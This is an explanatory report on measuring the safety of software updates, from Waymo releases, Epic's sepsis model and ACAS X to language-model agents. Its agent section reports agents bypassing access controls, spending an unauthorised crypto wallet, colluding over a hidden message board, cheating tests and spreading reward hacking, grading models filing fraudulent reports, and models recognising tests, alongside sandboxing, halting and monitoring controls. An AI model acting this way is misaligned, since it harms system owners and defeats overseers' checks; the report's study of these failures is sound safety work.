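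If *φ* is 100%, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no more. If *φ* is 99%, it must drive about 19 million miles without a death to reach the same 95% confidence. If *φ* is 80%, Zhao and colleagues report a distance of around 170 million miles, though their formula gives 177 million. Both figures are far more than the 69 million miles needed to assess the new version from scratch with the same 90% prior confidence.

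The least favourable prior has three cases, which explain the difference.

| Case | Probability if *φ* is 99% | Probability if *φ* is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both versions exactly meet the goal | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Both are slightly worse than human drivers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The old version is nearly perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The assessor here has no direct belief about the new version, whereas one starting from scratch would begin with 90% confidence in it. With *φ* at 80%, the two stated beliefs guarantee only a 70% chance that the new version meets the goal. Starting from scratch with 70% confidence would take 194 million miles, and the old version's record reduces that requirement by 17 million. With *φ* at 99%, the guaranteed chance is 89%. Starting from scratch at that confidence would take 79 million miles, and the old record cuts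 60 million of them.

The old version's record helps so little in the 80% case because it can't count against the third possibility, in which the old version is excellent and the update ruined it. Even if the old version had driven the best possible number of miles, the new one would need about 160 million. Any more clean miles by the old version would increase that requirement, because they make it more likely that the old version is nearly perfect, which in this prior is the case where the new version is bad.

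An assessor who can directly justify 90% confidence in the new version should therefore use that belief. If the assessor has only a comparison with the old version, improving that comparison helps more than collecting more miles on the old version. Waymo's cars drove nearly four million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 19 million miles takes about five weeks and 177 million takes most of a year, and by then the company may have replaced the software again.

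### The Epic sepsis model

Developers can be confident that a system will work in a new place and still be wrong. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the Epic sepsis model on their own hospital's records. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would score 50%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*,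 Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

The Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and that Epic disputed the study. At these rates, the model would raise an alert in nearly 200 of every 1,000 hospital stays, catching roughly 24 cases of sepsis and missing about 50.

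Much of the gap came from different definitions of success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model was learning to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one used by US health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, when an alert is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition.

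A different definition doesn't explain everything. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that in later tests at other hospitals, version 1's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during real use in 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Version 1 ran silently in the background, so the study could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site, scoring 0.82 to 0.92, while version 1 scored 0.65 to 0.84.

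The results still varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied a higher threshold from another hospital could miss many more cases than it expected. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

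Live use may also have made the model look more accurate than it is. The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients counted as having sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at every site, which suggests the effect was small.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the improved version 2, but more than 100 were still using version 1. Good average results also don't reliably predict results at a new site. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) found an average of 0.913 across many AI sepsis models, but an expected range of 0.660 to 0.983 in a comparable new population.

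### From tuning to routine monitoring in aviation

The repeated simulations during ACAS X's 15 months of tuning are an example of regression testing, which checks whether a new version does anything worse than the old one. Katz and colleagues note that rerunning the full simulations after each change takes a lot of computing time, and that engineers can use a fast surrogate model to choose which changes to test fully.

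A trial in regular flying, such as ACAS X's nine-month evaluation with airline pilots, is a good way to identify alerts that pilots find annoying or confusing. At the rate Kuchar and Drumm recorded for TCAS, 10,000 flight hours would produce about 86 advisories. But such a trial provides almost no evidence about collisions, since TCAS simulations produced about one near mid-air collision per 1.2 million hours.

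Monitoring continues after a system enters service. TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast every resolution advisory, along with information about the other aircraft. Regulators, airlines and researchers collect these broadcasts, and one US programme combines them with tracking data on nearby aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that this monitoring revealed conflicts between the TCAS logic and the way airspace is organised, which helped the developers of ACAS X greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

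A programme that starts from advisories can miss encounters in which the system should have issued an alert but didn't. TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet, so close passes there produce no broadcasts to collect. Finding them requires searching radar tracks for aircraft that came too close, whether or not there was an alert.

### How Waymo approves a release

Driverless car companies have no agreed procedure for deciding when a release is ready, as Waymo (2025) acknowledges. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses. The criteria include the collision avoidance test against the NIEON model driver, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules and how often a car stops where it shouldn't.

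For one criterion, Waymo estimates the new release's crash rate from real and simulated collisions and near-collisions, and compares it with the rates for human drivers and its own earlier releases. For another, it tracks how often engineers discover new kinds of situations that could cause severe injuries. If they keep finding new ones, the existing tests probably still have gaps.

The people who run each test report to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to loosen them after seeing the results. The board doesn't combine the criteria into one number, and failing one doesn't automatically block a release. But Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a deployment in the past, and that another led to restrictions on a deployment already under way. Waymo has not published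 the targets, and all of these groups are inside the company, so outsiders can't check how strictly it applies them.

When the board approves a release, it also sets limits. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, and cap the miles driven in total and in each city. A mileage cap limits the harm from a mistake. If engineers can only rule out rates above one serious crash per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes to at most 0.1.

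Some expansions also need approval from outside the company. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approved a change to Waymo's permitted operating conditions in November 2025, according to Waymo's filing with the state's utilities commission.

### Deciding when to withdraw a release

After launch, Waymo's monitoring team can suspend all or part of the service. A company can also set a numerical trigger for suspension in advance, but crashes are usually too rare for a trigger based on them to be sensitive.

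Suppose a company's previous release had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the same as Waymo's overall rate, and the company will withdraw the new release if it has four or more in its first 2 million miles. The company would withdraw a release with the same crash rate about 5% of the time, and one with twice the crash rate only 28% of the time. If the threshold were 12 crashes in 10 million miles, it would withdraw the worse release 69% of the time, but the test would require five times as many miles.

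Tracking more frequent events, such as close calls, gives an earlier warning. If close calls were 20 times as common as injury crashes and doubled along with them, a trigger with the same false alarm rate would catch the worse release about 99% of the time within 2 million miles. The company would first need evidence that close calls and crashes rise together.

Neither count would have revealed the school bus fault, which Waymo's monitoring first detected 33 days after the faulty release. A small first stage might not have helped. Austin's school district saw about 1.5 violations a week. If only 5% of the cars there had received the new software, the district would have seen one violation about every 13 weeks, and none during the school holidays.

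A regression test could have caught the fault sooner, but only if it included a stopped school bus and ran long enough for the waiting car to drive off. Waymo's criterion on traffic rules allows for a success rate per encounter. Engineers could use such a rate for stopped school buses to compare two releases, even if one had driven mostly in the summer.

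## Applying the methods to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large neural network trained on text chooses each step of a task, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page. Like a driverless car, it acts in a closed loop, and engineers can't check it by reading its learned parameters. But while a car's developers can list the roads it will use, an agent may receive any request that people can type, including requests meant to make it cause harm. Some of its requirements, such as "do not deceive the user", are also broader than avoiding a crash, which developers can define.

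### Requirements judged by another model

A formula can identify a near mid-air collision, but nobody has one for deception, and people can't read millions of conversations. Developers therefore usually have another language model judge each run. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models this way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

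A judge makes two kinds of error. Let *s* be the share of real failures it catches and *f* the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, then

measured rate = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one acceptable output in 1,000. If the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 outputs, the judge flags 9 of them and about 100 acceptable outputs, so the measured rate is 109 per 100,000. If a new version of the model halves the true rate, the measured rate falls by only 4%. The true rate can be calculated from the measured rate, but only if the judge's false-positive rate is known very precisely. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.8 acceptable outputs in 1,000 instead of 1, the same measured rate would imply 32 real failures per 100,000 instead of 10.

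People can remove most of the false alarms by reading the 109 flagged outputs. Misses are harder to find. This example has one among nearly 100,000 unflagged outputs, and a reviewer who read 5,000 of those would have a 5% chance of seeing it.

Judges can also fail in less regular ways. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got around a government website's access controls during a research task. The model grading the task marked some of the resulting responses correct and others incorrect. In another incident, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

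Replacing the judge with a strict mechanical check doesn't always help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One agent found it could redefine the symbols in an unproved statement to make the statement trivially true. The checker accepted the result because it correctly verified the logic but didn't check that the statement still meant what people intended. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

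### Forecasting rare failures before release

A failure that occurs once in 10 million requests will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occur.

Their method relies on a language model's replies being partly random. The researchers call a query's chance of producing a harmful reply its elicitation probability, which might be 1 in 10,000. They can often calculate it without waiting for a harmful reply, because the model assigns a probability to every word it might write. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to make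 a forecast for a larger number of queries.

The following invented example shows the calculation.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 464 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | −1.41 |

The score rises by about 0.41 with each tenfold increase in queries. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no harmful reply, but the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will produce a harmful reply about 1.7% of the times it is asked.

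Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. The method uses only the ten highest scores, so the result is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

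The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The second assumption has no parallel in aviation, because hostile users search for a model's weak points and can publish any wording that works, while the pilot of an intruding aircraft isn't trying to find an encounter that ACAS X handles badly.

Subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, needs a score that worsens as failure approaches, but there is no obvious way to measure how far a refusal is from a harmful answer. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs each reply through a judge, Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and records the numbers in the judge's last layer. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these numbers vary most, and a reply's position along that direction is its score.

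A high score is only a stand-in for a harmful reply, so the researchers correct for the difference using replies that have already been labelled:

*P*(harmful reply) = *P*(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that score high. If 2% of replies score high, half of those are harmful and recall is 80%, the estimated share of all replies that are harmful is 0.02 × 0.5/0.8, or 1.25%.

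The attacker in the main experiment was another language model that kept rewriting its request, and it succeeded in 5% to 25% of attempts. Wang and colleagues multiplied this success rate by an assumed share of hostile users and treated everyone else as harmless. With one hostile user in 1,000 and a success rate of 10%, one request in 10,000 gets a harmful reply.

The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. When the style of attack changed, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and measuring precision and recall again reduced it to 2.9%. The share of hostile users matters even more. If it is ten times what the developer assumed, the estimated failure rate is ten times too low, however well the simulation works.

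### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers who already have a model in use can draw test cases from real requests. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. They take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Judges then count the instances of misbehaviour. The approach resembles the replay of recorded encounters used to measure needless alerts from ACAS X, and it shares the weakness that the people recorded can't respond to the new system's behaviour.

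The team finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how the model behaved in use. The table shows rates for 5 of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
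| Making up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a browser as a calculator but presenting it as a search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The last two were in the wrong direction, and the forecast for calculator use was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5x across several releases.

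The simulation predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as assuming the same rates as its predecessor. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. But developers learn which rates have changed that much only after release, so they can't know in advance which forecasts to trust.

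The simulation had a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in 7.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, rather than changes in what users asked. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering would not solve the problem of rare failures, however. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

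Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A coding session can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and servers that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the result of each command. The simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, results from other sessions and read-only network services.

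To check realism, another model tried to pick the real session when shown a real and a simulated one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% before the simulator had these aids. This shows that one model couldn't tell them apart, which is weaker than showing that agents misbehave equally often in both. The record of the original session also helps less when the new model takes a different path, which may be how an unfamiliar failure begins.

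### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A failure rate measured in tests applies in use only if the system behaves the same way in both. ACAS X receives the same kinds of numbers in a simulator as in flight, and has no input that would let it treat a simulation differently. A language model reads text that may reveal that the situation is artificial, so it could behave differently in a test.

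Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests it is given. If its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it recognises a test, its failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But if it recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 30 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 10%, and more tests of the same kind help very little.

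Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts of its own conversations was a test. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Most of the tests seemed to be identifiable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one during a task, or may notice it without behaving differently. The researchers therefore also examined the reasoning the model wrote before replying. In tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend, GPT-5.2 mentioned that it was being tested in 27% of runs, compared with only 0.018% of real conversations. A model might also recognise a test without writing this down, so the figures can't measure how often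 recognition affected its behaviour.

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, but rare and severe failures seldom appear in those conversations. Developers look for these failures with specially written scenarios, which models most easily recognise as tests.

### Incident reports without exposure

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had publicly reported 19 incidents in which its agents took actions that nobody had authorised. In one that Forlini describes, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. Like failures found by a search, these incidents show what can go wrong. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI has not said how much the agents were used.

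If the 19 incidents had come from 10 million agent tasks, the rate would be 1.9 per million, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.0 if the incidents were independent. With these figures for each model, outsiders could check whether a new version was doing better than the last. The exposure would have to cover the same activity as the incidents. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that six of the incidents involved unreleased models in training and evaluation, so dividing by the number of customer tasks would be wrong. For attempts to get around access controls, the most useful exposure would be the number of times an agent met such a control, just as the number of stopped school buses a car encounters matters more than the miles it has driven.

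The count of incidents would still be incomplete if exposure were published. Most of the 19 happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, so a rate calculated in July would have been too low. The smaller number of incidents since June doesn't show that the agents have improved, because some recent incidents may still be undiscovered. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, which could raise the count even if the agents behave better. It has also cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, so the earlier incidents happened under conditions that no longer apply.

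### Agents that copy one another

The interval from 1.1 to 3.0 also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hacking test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently. About 1,200 of them contacted each other through a hidden message board, shared over 70,000 messages and files, and broke into real systems. An analyst could count this as one failure or as 1,200.

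*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. The cheating rate was 7% among agents working alone and 94% among agents that could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

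Catching a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading to other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's records also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Dependence of this kind makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. If *N* agents work in groups of *m*, and the correlation between two agents in the same group is *ρ*, the sample is worth about as much as

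*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. Suppose 30% of the agents cheat in 12 networks of 256. Treating the 3,072 agents as independent gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. With a correlation of only 0.1, the sample is worth about 116 independent agents, and the margin is 8.3 points.

The effect on a clean record is larger still. If none of the 3,072 agents cheated, the calculation for independent trials would put the cheating rate below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. But if a single cheat tends to spread through a network, evaluators need to know how often a network gets a first cheat, and 12 clean networks show only that this happens in fewer than 22% of networks. Evaluators would need to run more networks to lower that bound, because running more agents in the same 12 would add little.

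Cheating depends on the task as well as the network. Vaid found that up to 30% of agents cheated on the first problem in networks without warnings, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, which suggests that its cheating rate in that situation is below about 3.5%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so these percentages do not show how often agents fail in ordinary work.

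Agents can fail together even without communicating, because copies of one model may respond to the same situation in the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. That model may still make some of the same errors as the agents, just as the separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

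### How developers argue that agents are safe

Since nobody can yet show that an agent's failure rate is very low, developers also try to limit the harm a failure can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments. When its staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale.

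Some of the safeguards are specific enough to test. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If 300 independent drills all succeeded, OpenAI could claim with 95% confidence that the halt fails less than 1% of the time under the conditions of the drills. That result would not cover an agent that tried to interfere with the halt, and even a successful halt could leave the agent up to 35 seconds to act.

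Isolation works best before release. Many customers want agents that can use the internet and change real files, so after release the safety argument depends more on how the model behaves and whether monitoring catches its failures. These are the hardest quantities to measure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges with each new level of capability.

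Outside assessors with access to the company's systems can check parts of the argument. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. With access to the logs, assessors could measure how much usage the incident reports cover and read a random sample of the sessions that the judges passed. They could also record the company's forecasts before a release and compare them with what happened. How much of this they can do depends on the scope they agree with OpenAI.

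Real conversations are private, so researchers without such access rarely see them. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The comparison covered only chats, so it doesn't show whether public data could predict agents' behaviour.
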